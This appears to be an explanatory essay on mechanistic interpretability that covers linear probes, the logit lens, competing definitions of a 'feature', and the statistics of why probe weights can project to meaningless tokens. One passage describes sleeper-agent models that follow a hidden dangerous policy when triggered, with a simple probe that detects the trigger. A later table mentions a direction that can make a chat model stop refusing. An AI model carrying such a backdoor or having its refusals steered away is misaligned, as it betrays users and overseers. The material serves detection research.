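# Must a probe direction align with the output vocabulary to count as a feature of a language model?

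## What are probe directions and vocabulary projections?

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, changes those numbers over many steps, and converts the result into a prediction of the next piece of text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the intermediate numbers represent and how the model computes with them. Two of their simplest tools involve directions, which are particular ways for the whole list of numbers to shift at once. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on the intermediate numbers to predict some property of the text, such as whether a film review is positive. Training the probe produces a direction. A vocabulary projection ranks every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary by how strongly a given direction promotes it, so that a person can read the top of the list.

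The two tools don't always agree. A probe that accurately detects positive reviews can project to unrelated fragments rather than to words like "great" and "wonderful". It is unclear whether such a direction still counts as a feature of the model (roughly, a meaningful unit that the model computes with). To see why, we need to know what happens between the input and the output.

### One token's path through the model

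Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Models differ in how they split text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026).

The model then turns each token into a vector by looking up the token's row in an embedding matrix, W_E, which has one row per vocabulary token. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and each vector has 1,600 entries. GPT-2 also adds a vector that marks the token's position, while most newer models handle position inside the layers.

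In that model 48 layers follow, each with two blocks. The attention block mixes in information from the vectors at the same position and at earlier ones. The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it:

h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position an activation. Because the blocks only add to the stream, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it at any depth as the sum of the embedding and the contributions of every block up to that point. A contribution from layer 3 is still a term in the sum at layer 40, though a later block may have added something that cancels it.

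A block "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the stream by its weights, and "writes to" the stream when it adds its output. A neuron in an MLP block does both. It takes the dot product of the stream with a reading vector, applies a nonlinear function, scales a writing vector by the result, and adds the scaled vector to the stream.

After the last layer the model normalises the vector, which means that it rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Then it multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, W_U:

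logits = W_U Norm(h_final)

W_U has one row per vocabulary token, so this step produces one score per token, called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a competent model produces a vector that has a larger dot product with the row for "Paris" than with any of the other 50,000 or so rows. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for W_E and W_U, but other models learn separate ones.

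### Linear probes

A linear probe extracts a single number from an activation h:

score = w·h + b

The probe weight vector w has as many entries as h, and b is a constant. The dot product of w and h multiplies their matching entries and adds the products, so the score rises as h moves in the direction of w. A score above zero counts as a "yes".

To train the probe, a researcher collects texts with known labels, say a thousand reviews marked positive or negative, and runs them through the model without changing the model's weights. For each text she records the activation at a chosen layer and position. The last token is a common choice, but some studies average over all positions, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes. A standard fitting procedure then adjusts w and b to reduce the errors on these examples. With 1,600 weights to adjust and only a thousand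 reviews, the probe could probably fit even randomly assigned labels without a mistake, so its accuracy on the training texts means very little. The researcher therefore judges the probe by its accuracy on held-out texts, which she did not use in the fitting.

Held-out accuracy measures how well a weighted sum of the activation's entries predicts the label on new texts like those used to train the probe. If it is high, the property is decodable at that layer. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses, so the model may never use a decodable property.

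Some probes need hardly any training. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024 in the prompt, makes them follow a hidden, dangerous policy. MacDiarmid's group wrote pairs of short exchanges in which the assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. They averaged the activations for each answer and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered input scored higher than a random untriggered one more than 99 times in 100. They attributed this success to the distance between the two clusters of activations, which was so large that many directions would have separated them. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the high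 accuracy which of those directions, if any, the model's later layers use.

### The logit lens

The idea of using W_U on the inside of a model comes from a blog post. GPT-2 applies its final normalisation and its unembedding matrix once, after layer 48. In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT*, applied the same steps to the activations after earlier layers and named the method the logit lens:

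LogitLens(h_ℓ) = W_U Norm(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) both give the formula in this form, while Barez and colleagues leave out the normalisation. Either version shows which token the model would predict if it skipped all the remaining layers.

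On GPT-2, the lens's guesses made sense surprisingly early. The first layers sometimes gave nonsense, later layers gave shallow guesses of the right grammatical kind or register, and the layers after those gave better ones. In one test on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the early guess after "an aut" was "oreceptor", which later layers changed to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the lens first gave "million" and then settled on a comma (the abstract has "billion").

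Nothing in GPT-2's training forces the middle layers to be readable like this. In the same post, nostalgebraist imagined a model that performs the same computation, except that every layer first rotates the vector in some arbitrary way. No information would be lost, but W_U would produce garbage at every layer before the last. Two things make such scrambling unlikely. Since the blocks add to a shared stream, the vector keeps its coordinates from one layer to the next unless training favours changing them. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes spread over the layers. These are only tendencies, and the lens works much less well on some other models.

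The post also describes the lens missing something on GPT-2 itself. The text explained what people sometimes mean when they say "plasma" and then began a second sentence with the same wording. GPT-2 correctly predicted a second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word quite low at that position until the very last layers. The information had to be somewhere, since the model used it. A later addition to the post describes a trace at the position of the first "plasma", where the word stayed unusually high in the ranking from layer to layer. According to the post, the lens shows only some of the information in the activations.

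### Reading an activation and reading a direction

An activation is a vector that the model computed for one particular text. Researchers also multiply W_U by vectors that aren't tied to a particular text, such as the weights of a neuron or a probe. Many of them call this the logit lens too, although the output means something different.

For an activation h, the output is a provisional prediction that can be compared with the model's final prediction for the same text. A fixed direction d has no text to predict from, so W_U d instead gives the amount that adding d to the final vector would raise each token's logit, ignoring normalisation. This is vocabulary projection in the strict sense. The direction promotes the tokens with the highest values and suppresses those with the lowest. Both ends are worth checking, because reversing the sign of d swaps them.

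The final normalisation is hard to apply to a direction because its scale factor depends on the whole activation, and a direction is not tied to any particular activation. Zhang and colleagues multiply the direction by W_U without normalising it, whereas Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, first normalises the direction as if it were an activation. Rescaling alone would not change the ranking of tokens, but the normalisation also multiplies each entry by a learned weight, which can change it, so two papers may get somewhat different lists from the same direction.

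A vocabulary projection also produces top-scoring tokens for any direction, even a random one, because W_U gives each of the 50,257 tokens a score. The evidence comes from whether those top tokens are related. Usually a person judges this by eye, as Rai and colleagues note, although some groups have used another language model.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide many directions to project. An SAE is a separate network that learns, without labels, to reconstruct each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called an SAE latent, has one vector used to measure how active the latent is in a given activation and a second vector that the SAE adds to its reconstruction. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many latents as the activation has entries. If a latent's second vector projects to "Food" and "food", researchers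 label it a food latent.

### Direct and indirect paths to the output

Suppose someone adds a small multiple α of a direction d to the stream after layer 10 of a 48-layer model. The stream is a sum, so the addition is still there at the end, and W_U multiplies it along with everything else. That is the direct path from the direction to the output. Layers 11 to 48, however, have also received a changed stream, and their own outputs change in response:

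change in h_final = αd + (changes in the outputs of all later blocks)

Everything in the bracket belongs to the indirect path. A vocabulary projection computes W_U d and therefore covers the first term only.

The two terms can differ completely. For example, d might line up with no sensible group of rows in W_U but closely match the reading vector of a layer 20 neuron whose writing vector points towards "Paris". Adding d then activates the neuron, which adds its writing vector to the stream and raises the logit of "Paris". Projecting the writing vector would put "Paris" near the top, but projecting d would give noise, even though d caused the whole effect. The writing vectors of real neurons often project to groups of related words, such as "press", "news" and "media", an example cited by Zhang and colleagues. Attention can also carry the effect of d to later positions in the text, and W_U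 d doesn't capture the effect on predictions there.

Researchers can capture both paths at once by intervening: they change an activation, run the rest of the model from there, and measure how the output changes. One such intervention is ablation, which sets a whole activation to zero or to an average value, or subtracts only the part of h that lies along one direction w, leaving h − (w·h / w·w) w. If the behaviour gets worse, the model probably relied on what was removed, though an ablation can also disrupt the model simply by producing activations unlike those produced during training.

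Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In a demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues, a model completed "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When they replaced an activation at layer 20 with one from the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the model answered "Paris". The logit lens had ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for the activation from "Tower". This is a single example chosen to teach the method, but it shows that later layers can use information in an activation that its top token doesn't indicate.

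Steering adds a vector v to an activation h at a chosen strength α, h′ = h + αv, to test whether the model's behaviour shifts as expected. Nadaf steered six models of seven to nine billion parameters with "function vectors". Each vector was the average activation on prompts with worked examples of a task, such as giving antonyms, minus the average activation on prompts without examples. With the best choice of layer and strength, some of these vectors brought the models above 90% accuracy on the task, even though the top tokens in their vocabulary projections were incoherent to a reader.

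Function vectors have a demonstrated effect, whereas the only evidence that comes with a probe's weight vector is its accuracy as a classifier. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes linear probes for importance in reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. It reports that multiplying each layer's weight vector by W_U produced no meaningful tokens for any model, dataset or layer. One list at layer 0 begins with "aea", "agua", ".cool" and "cko". At layer 11, "_logic" and "imaginative" might look meaningful, but the same list contains "_UPLOAD" and "mou".

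So a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers can predict something real about a text even when projecting the weights onto the output vocabulary gives no meaningful set of tokens. The model may use that direction even though no token corresponds to it, in which case the vocabulary projection was the wrong test. Or the probe may have found a pattern that the model never uses.

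## What makes a direction a feature?

Researchers use the word "feature" in at least four ways, and whether an accurate probe with an unreadable projection has found one depends on which meaning is meant. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, an influential study of how small networks store information, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found the term "quite challenging" to define. They considered three working definitions and thought it important not to settle on one too early.

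### Four definitions

The most permissive definition counts as a feature any property that a linear probe can predict from the activations. It resembles an old idea in philosophy, that one thing represents another by carrying information about it, as smoke does about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects this idea with probing and concludes that, if the idea is right, there is "no special barrier to LLMs representing the world". Under the decodability definition, an accurate probe has found a feature, whatever tokens its direction projects to.

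Carrying information is a very weak requirement, however. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, the vectors that a language model such as Google's BERT computes for a sentence carry as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. A sufficiently powerful probe could therefore extract from those vectors anything it could extract from the text. The definition is selective only because it includes the word "linearly".

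Dunefsky and Cohan (2024), in *Observable Propagation*, define a feature as a simple function of a layer's activations, "the value of which is important for the model's computation". They call the feature linear if the function is a dot product with a fixed vector, so a linear feature is a reading vector that the model itself uses.

They can find such vectors from the model's weights, with almost no data. Suppose we want to know what makes a model prefer "she" to "he". Let n be a vector with 1 in the position for "she", −1 in the position for "he" and 0 everywhere else, so that its dot product with the logits gives the difference between the two. An attention head, one of several units that work side by side in an attention block, multiplies the vectors it reads by a matrix W_OV. If we hold fixed how much attention the head pays to each token and ignore normalisation, the feature vector is

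(W_U W_OV)^T n

The dot product of this vector with a token's activation is proportional to that token's direct contribution, through that head, to the preference for "she". Nobody had to label any texts or name what the vector tracks. An ordinary probe's direction isn't guaranteed to have any such function, so under the functional definition, the probe's accuracy doesn't settle whether the direction is a feature. A meaningless list of tokens doesn't settle it either, unless there is some reason that directions the model uses must correspond to tokens.

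Other researchers include meaning in the definition of a feature. Much of this usage comes from work on image recognition, where people found neurons that responded to curves, dog heads or cars. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues set out a research programme called Circuits. Barez and colleagues say it treated networks as "compositions of interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms". Elhage and colleagues likewise based the term on the "interpretable properties of the input" that they saw neurons respond to.

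Under Barez and colleagues' definition, a feature's activation must both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. They aren't quite consistent about whether people have to understand the concept. In one sentence they tie features to a "human-interpretable concept", but their formal definition mentions only a concept, and they allow concepts that have no natural human description. A probe for positive reviews at least has a proposed meaning, since the researcher chose the labels.

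Finally, some researchers think of features as the basic units from which a model composes its activations. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define them as units that "cannot be further decomposed into simpler independent factors". In the linear version of this picture, an activation is a weighted sum:

h ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, and each x is the strength of that feature in the current text, which is usually zero. There can be more directions than h has entries. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two numbers. When the features were rarely present, the networks stored more than two of them by using directions that weren't at right angles, which the researchers call superposition. They give three working definitions of a feature and mainly had in mind "neurons in sufficiently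 large models", which roughly means a property that would get its own neuron in a large enough network.

A direction can be a basic unit even if no one has named what it represents. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a procedure in which researchers collect activations, train an SAE on them, and then try to interpret the directions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes between methods that start with a network's components and look for their roles, and methods that start with a role and look for components that fill it. Probing is the second kind, so the direction a probe finds may not be a basic unit. If a model stores praise for the acting, the plot and the music along three separate directions, a probe for positive reviews will probably read a mixture of them. The probe could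 be very accurate even though its direction can be divided into simpler parts.

The definitions describe different kinds of vector. The directions d in the sum are writing vectors, because they add up to the activation. Dunefsky and Cohan's linear features are reading vectors, as is a probe's weight vector.

### Harding's three criteria

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took conditions on representation that are common in the philosophy of cognitive science and turned them into tests for language models. She proposes three:

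- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

The criteria apply to a pattern of activations, by which she means the activations at one place in the model across all the inputs of a task.

A probe might predict, for example, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A good model continuing "The man with the children" will put far more probability on "is" than on "are".

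To test for information, a researcher trains the probe and measures its average loss on held-out sentences. The loss here is cross-entropy, which is high when the probe is confident and wrong. A low loss guarantees a certain amount of mutual information between the property Z and the activation h, which is the reduction in uncertainty about Z from learning h:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − expected loss

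H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If half the subjects are singular, H(Z) is 1 bit, so an expected loss of 0.1 bits would show that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits of information about number. Harding counts the information criterion as met when the probe's loss falls below a chosen threshold.

To test whether the model uses the information about number in h, the researcher removes some of this information, leaves h otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse. But nobody knows how the later layers extract number, if they do, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The change must make every successful and plausible number probe less certain, while probes for other properties, such as the grammatical structure of the sentence, give almost the same answers as before. Otherwise the researcher might scramble the grammatical structure, see the output get worse,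 and wrongly conclude that the model had been using number. The researcher can't train every possible probe, so in practice she would train several and compare her intervention with random changes of the same size.

The output also has to get worse in the expected way. Harding quotes a referee's example in which the model initially gives 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If the intervention moves both to 50%, the model has lost the distinction between singular and plural. If the model instead gives 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", its prediction may be worse, but the model still makes the distinction, so the result isn't evidence that the intervention removed grammatical number.

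Testing for misrepresentation requires a case in which the model fails. Suppose it continues our sentence with "are", perhaps because the activation h marks the subject as plural after the word "children". The researcher edits h until the number probes classify the subject as singular, again without changing the other probes' outputs. If "is" becomes more likely, the original activation misrepresented the number of the subject. Harding gives a hypothetical example in which BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it misclassifies "waltzes" as a verb.

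The accuracy of the number probe establishes only the first of these, information. None of the three depends on the vocabulary projection, so a probe with a meaningless projection could be part of the evidence for all of them. Several successful probes for number may also have quite different weight vectors. For Harding, the pattern of activations represents number, and each weight vector is a proxy for how later layers might read that pattern. A weight vector with a meaningless projection might be a poor proxy, but that wouldn't show that the model fails to represent the property. She does suggest that a researcher could intervene on an early layer, then apply the logit lens to the activations of each later layer to follow the effect.

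Harding includes misrepresentation among her criteria because she wants representations to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself, and also objects that Harding makes representation relative to a task. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) has its own versions of the information and use criteria but considers misrepresentation redundant for its purposes. Harding calls her criteria building blocks for a theory and doesn't claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient. The dispute hardly matters for most probes, because there isn't enough evidence about them to reach the question of misrepresentation.

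### How function and interpretability come apart

Function depends on what the model does with a direction, and interpretability on what people can work out about it. Either can occur without the other, as these examples suggest:

| | People can state what it tracks | People can't state what it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| **Later computation depends on it** | A direction that makes a chat model refuse requests, or stop refusing them | Faint pixel patterns that make an image classifier mistake one object for another |
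| **No dependence found** | The direction of an accurate probe for a named property that fails to steer the model | A direction chosen at random |

The refusal direction comes from a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues. Barez and colleagues warn that it may be only one of several structures that a model uses to represent refusal. Bereska and Gavves describe how pixel patterns too faint for people to notice can cause a network to make mistakes. On one interpretation, the network relies on features that people can't interpret. It is harder to be sure that a language model has such features, because someone may later find a way to describe them.

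Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list accurate probes that don't steer reliably as a problem practitioners often meet. This is the least secure example in the table, because a failed attempt at steering doesn't prove that the model ignores the direction. The researcher may have chosen the wrong strength or watched the wrong behaviour. Random directions are a common baseline, and Harding describes experiments that compare removing a probe's directions with removing equally many random ones. Even a random direction overlaps slightly with many that matter, so removing it usually has a small effect, and the difference between the table's rows is a matter of degree.

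### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Whether a person can say what a direction tracks depends partly on what she examines. If she examines the output tokens, she can understand a writing vector that promotes "press", "news" and "media", but she can't make sense of the tokens from the importance probes for reasoning models.

A researcher could instead look at the inputs. She would run many texts through the model, pick out the passages where the activation has the largest dot product with the direction, and see what they have in common. A second language model can read these passages and describe what they share, and researchers then score the description by how well it predicts the direction's activity on new text. Joshi and colleagues caution that such scores can be high even for random structure, and that a good description of the inputs doesn't confirm that the direction has any causal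 role.

A researcher could also interpret a direction by steering with it or ablating it and describing how the model's behaviour changes. People can understand Nadaf's function vectors this way, even though their projections onto the output vocabulary are incoherent. For example, one might make the model give antonyms.

A direction may be interpretable in one of these ways but not the others. Elhage and colleagues mention some neurons in language models that people can recognise from their inputs, because they distinguish between words shared by several languages, and others that people can recognise from their outputs, because they help to produce particular words. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and changing its activation moves the output towards or away from blue things. This neuron would be easy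 to interpret both from its inputs and by experiment.

A probe's training labels already suggest a description of the inputs it responds to, but that description could be wrong. A probe trained to find important reasoning steps might really respond to long ones, and its highest-scoring passages could reveal the mistake. None of this depends on the probe's vocabulary projection. Joshi and colleagues compare the general situation to two iron filings that look and weigh the same but can be told apart only with a magnet, because one of them is magnetised.

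### Should interpretability be part of the definition?

There is a good practical case for calling a direction a feature only if we can say what it tracks. Otherwise, we can draw few testable predictions from the claim that it is a feature. If we call it the "blue" direction, we can predict which texts will activate it and what should happen when we remove it. Harding's test for use depends on this knowledge, because a researcher can't recognise the expected change in the output without knowing which property she removed. If she removes an unnamed direction and the model gets worse, the cause may simply be that she disrupted the model. Unnamed directions are also hard to use. An engineer monitoring a deployed model could see that direction 4,071 was unusually active, but she wouldn't know whether that indicated a problem.

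The trouble is that features would then depend on the observer. Sharkey and colleagues discuss a network that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) using a strategy based on Fourier analysis, which represents numbers as waves. The network was doing this calculation before researchers understood it, so it would be odd to say that the directions it used became features only when someone worked out their purpose. Bereska and Gavves favour a definition that doesn't depend on human concepts, partly because they expect features to become more abstract as models surpass human abilities.

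Whether a direction has a function also depends partly on the observer, who has to choose the task and decide how large a change in the output counts. Harding accepts that this threshold depends on what we want to explain. Once those choices are fixed, the result depends on the model, but whether people can name the direction still depends on what they know and which methods they have tried.

Joshi and colleagues avoid the problem by calling any subspace of a model's representations a feature (a single direction is the simplest case) and treating its meaning as a separate empirical question. But then a random direction is a feature too, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. It seems better to require that a feature have a function and to use separate names for function and interpretability. A functional feature is a direction whose value later computation depends on, and an interpretable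 feature is one whose meaning a person can state and check. The practical arguments for interpretability are reasons to look for functional features that people can also understand, but they don't show that a direction the model relies on stops being a feature because the output tokens it aligns with look like nonsense.

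## Why can an accurate probe project to meaningless tokens?

The clearest case so far of an accurate probe with an unreadable projection comes from *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, in which Yaniv Nikankin and four colleagues trained probes to identify important reasoning steps. The probes distinguished the steps a model needed from those it could do without about four times in five, yet their weights projected to fragments with no connection to importance. Part of the explanation is probably statistical. A probe's weights are fitted to compute a good score, and they can point in a very different direction from the one in which activations move as the score changes.

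### The importance probes

Nikankin and colleagues studied five reasoning models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, three DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and OLMo-3-7B-Think. They gave the models problems from two mathematics datasets, HARP (4,780 problems) and MATH-500 (500). They kept only the problems that a model solved with written reasoning but usually failed without it, and split the reasoning into steps of about a sentence each.

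To label the steps, the researchers first used gradients to measure how strongly each one influenced later ones. They discarded the steps with little direct or indirect influence on the answer and labelled them "removable". Then they tried deleting the remaining steps one at a time, starting with the least influential. They kept a deletion only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and still assigned the shortened text a fairly high probability. They labelled the surviving steps "important". They left the steps deleted in this second round unlabelled, because they regard importance as a matter of degree and wanted clear cases from both ends. The probes' task was therefore easier than classifying every step in a chain.

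The paper's main results come from a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with a hidden layer of 128 units, which reached 80% to 84% accuracy. It has no single weight vector to project, so for the vocabulary projection the researchers used a linear probe with one weight for every entry of the activation at every layer. Depending on the model, the linear probe's accuracy was between 75.0% and 80.4% on HARP and between 79.5% and 85.6% on MATH-500, compared with 50% for guessing. It was a little worse than the network on HARP and about as good on MATH-500, so its weights are worth trying to explain.

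Several controls, mostly run with the non-linear probe, suggest that the accuracy is real. Probes trained on random labels stayed at 50%. When the researchers made new labels by deleting steps in random order instead of by gradient, accuracy was still 75% to 83%, so the probes weren't just reproducing the gradient calculation. Activations from untrained models with random weights gave lower accuracy, though still above chance, so some of the signal is present in the text and survives random processing. The linear probe's accuracy on HARP fell sharply, to between 57% and 71%, when the model saw a step without the problem and the reasoning before it.

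The accuracy figures may be slightly too high. The researchers report each probe's best held-out accuracy over 30 rounds of training. They also describe splitting the labelled steps, rather than the problems, into training and test sets, so steps from one chain of reasoning could end up in both. Neither choice seems likely to explain a gap of 25 points or more.

The researchers produced the lists of unrelated tokens by multiplying each layer's share of the linear weights by W_U. In the list for layer 23, six of the top ten tokens are three-digit numbers such as "037" and "944", and several of the bottom ten are the letter "d" attached to a bracket or an equals sign. Nobody would guess "importance" from these patterns. The researchers took the results to suggest that the probes don't work through vocabulary directions that people can easily read.

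They didn't test whether the models use these directions. They deleted steps, replaced them with filler or paraphrases, and in one experiment replaced a step's activations with averages from other contexts, but they report no intervention along a probe's weight vector.

Projecting one layer's weights from a probe that covers all layers is also a problem. Activations at neighbouring layers, such as 10 and 11, are usually very similar, so a probe that takes both as input can subtract one from the other to isolate what layer 11 added. It would then have large layer 10 weights that only cancel most of the layer 11 activation, and projecting those weights on their own would tell us very little. The researchers also trained separate probes on single layers, which were less accurate, but they projected the weights from the joint probe.

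### Weights that cancel noise

Brain researchers faced the same difficulty before large language models existed. They train linear classifiers on recordings from many sensors, for example to tell whether a person is imagining moving the left hand or the right. The sensors with large weights are not necessarily near the relevant brain activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut in the wrong place.

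Their simplest example has two sensors. Sensor 1 records the signal of interest plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat. Sensor 2 records only the disturbance. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract sensor 2 from sensor 1, which gives them weights of −1 and 1. Sensor 2's weight is as large in magnitude as sensor 1's, although sensor 2 contains nothing about the signal.

In a language model, the entries of the activation correspond to the sensors. For a probe that detects positive reviews, everything else in the activation is a disturbance, including the topic, the grammar and the position in the text. If a disturbance affects the entries that carry sentiment and also appears in other entries, the probe can use those other entries to subtract it.

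We can work out the best weights exactly in a simple case. Suppose that positive and negative reviews produce two clouds of activations with the same shape and different centres. Let S be the covariance matrix within each cloud, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together, and let d be the difference between the two centres. A probe with weight vector w gives the two classes average scores that differ by w·d, and the variance of its scores within each class is w^T S w. A good probe makes the difference large compared with the spread, so we want the w that maximises

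(w·d)² / (w^T S w)

The maximum occurs when S w is proportional to d. Up to an arbitrary scale, the solution is

w = S^-1 d

If both clouds are Gaussian and the classes are equally common, no classifier can be more accurate than this one. Its accuracy is then Φ(½√(d^T S^-1 d)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As the number of examples grows, logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, approaches the same direction.

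The matrix S^-1 makes w differ from d by reducing the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot and increasing it on directions in which they vary little. The two vectors point in the same direction only in special cases, such as when all activation entries vary equally and independently, which is unlikely in a trained network.

Consider an activation with only two entries. Let d = (1, 0), so the classes differ in the first entry and not at all in the second. Both entries have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9, so within each class they nearly always rise and fall together. The best weights are

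w = S^-1 d = (5.26, −4.74)

The probe uses the second entry to predict the noise in the first and subtracts that noise. This raises its accuracy to 87%, compared with 69% for a probe that uses the mean difference d as its weight vector. Someone who looked only at the weights would think both entries carried the property.

Multiplying w by S undoes the distortion and recovers (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues recommend interpreting this kind of vector, which they call the activation pattern, instead of w. They prove that for any linear score, exactly one pattern makes the activation equal to the pattern times the score plus a remainder uncorrelated with the score. For a single score, each entry of the pattern is proportional to the covariance between the matching entry of the activation and the score.

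Their formula uses the covariance of all the activations pooled together, which I will write as C in place of the within-class covariance S.

When the classes are equally common, C = S + ¼dd^T, so the pattern C w points in the same direction as d but is longer (2.3 times as long in the example).

The disturbance can be another feature rather than random noise. Suppose a model writes sentiment along (1, 0) and formality along (0.8, 0.6), which are not perpendicular. A reading vector that detects sentiment and ignores formality must be perpendicular to (0.8, 0.6), as (1, −1.33) is. Its larger entry in magnitude is the second, a coordinate that sentiment never changes. Superposition, in which feature directions overlap, should therefore make reading and writing vectors differ even if nothing in the activation is random.

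Experiments with small structured inputs fit this account. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) models a hidden state as a sum in which each item, such as a digit, combines with a role, such as its place in a sequence. The researchers fitted an encoder to reproduce how the network writes these combinations, then calculated probe weights by inverting the encoder's output layer instead of training a probe on labelled activations. On digit sequences and subject-verb-object sentences, the calculated probes were largely as accurate as trained ones and did worse at the same positions. This shows that inverting the writing step is enough to produce a good probe, although it doesn't prove that the two kinds of probe have the same weights.

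### What the two projections measure

Let u_t be the row of W_U for token t. Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens gives the token a score of u_t·h on an activation h, and the probe gives the activation a score of w·h. Over many texts, the covariance between the two scores is

Cov(u_t·h, w·h) = u_t^T C w = u_t·(C w)

The right-hand side is the projection of the pattern, so this projection ranks tokens by how strongly their lens scores rise and fall with the probe's score on real text. If "wonderful" tends to have a higher lens score when the probe detects a positive review, it will rank high.

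Projecting the raw weights gives u_t·w, which is how much adding w to the activation would change the token's lens score. In the two-entry example, adding w raises the first entry and lowers the second by nearly as much. Real activations rarely change this way, because the two entries normally rise and fall together.

Now suppose the vocabulary contains a concept token with unembedding vector (1, 0), which matches the real difference between the classes, and an unrelated token with vector (0, −1.2).

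| | Raw weights (5.26, −4.74) | Pattern, scaled to (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Concept token (1, 0)** | 5.26 | 1 |
| **Unrelated token (0, −1.2)** | 5.68 | 0 |

The raw projection ranks the unrelated token first because that token's unembedding vector happens to line up with the part of w that cancels noise, even though the token's lens score does not covary with the probe's score. A reader who sees a meaningless token at the top of the list might conclude that the probe is unrelated to the concept.

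The raw weights mislead more when the entries vary together more strongly. If the covariance were 0.3 instead of 0.9, the weights would be (1.10, −0.33), and the concept token would rank first with a score of 1.10 against 0.40. Cancelling noise would also add very little to the probe's accuracy, which would be 70%. Large distortions occur in probes that get much of their accuracy from cancelling noise.

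The raw projection is also flawed because it depends on the units of each entry. Suppose we double every value of the second entry. We then have to halve the probe's second weight to −2.37 to keep its scores the same, and change the unrelated token's vector to (0, −0.6) to keep the model's logits the same. But the unrelated token's raw projection falls from 5.68 to 1.42, and the concept token moves to the top. The projections of the pattern remain 1 and 0.

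The dot product of w and u_t changes with the units of the activations because both are reading vectors. The pattern is a writing vector, so its dot product with a reading vector is the same in any units. This matters in practice because the learned weights in a model's final normalisation rescale the activation entries. Many researchers also standardise activations before training a probe, dividing each entry by its standard deviation. They then have to divide the probe's weights by the same standard deviations before comparing them with anything in the model's own coordinates.

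### How far apart the vectors are in real models

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured the gap between probe accuracy and token interpretability in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They took activations from the models' written reasoning and copied each one into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. They trained linear probes to predict this label on 25 reasoning tasks at three layers of each model, for a total of 150 probes. They split the data by question so that activations from the same chain of reasoning never appeared in both the training and test sets. At the middle of the three layers, the average AUROC was 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen (chance is 0.5).

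For each probe, they used cosine similarity to compare the weight vector, the pattern and the difference between the two class means. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The pattern and the mean difference were almost identical, with a median cosine of 0.99 in both models. The weight vector was far from both, and its median cosine with the pattern was 0.30 in LLaMA and 0.23 in Qwen, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees.

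So the simple two-cloud calculation describes these probes fairly well, and the distortion is large. A cosine of 0.30 means only 9% of the weight vector's squared length lies along the pattern. The other 91% does not describe how the two classes differ, but it can affect every token's score in a raw projection.

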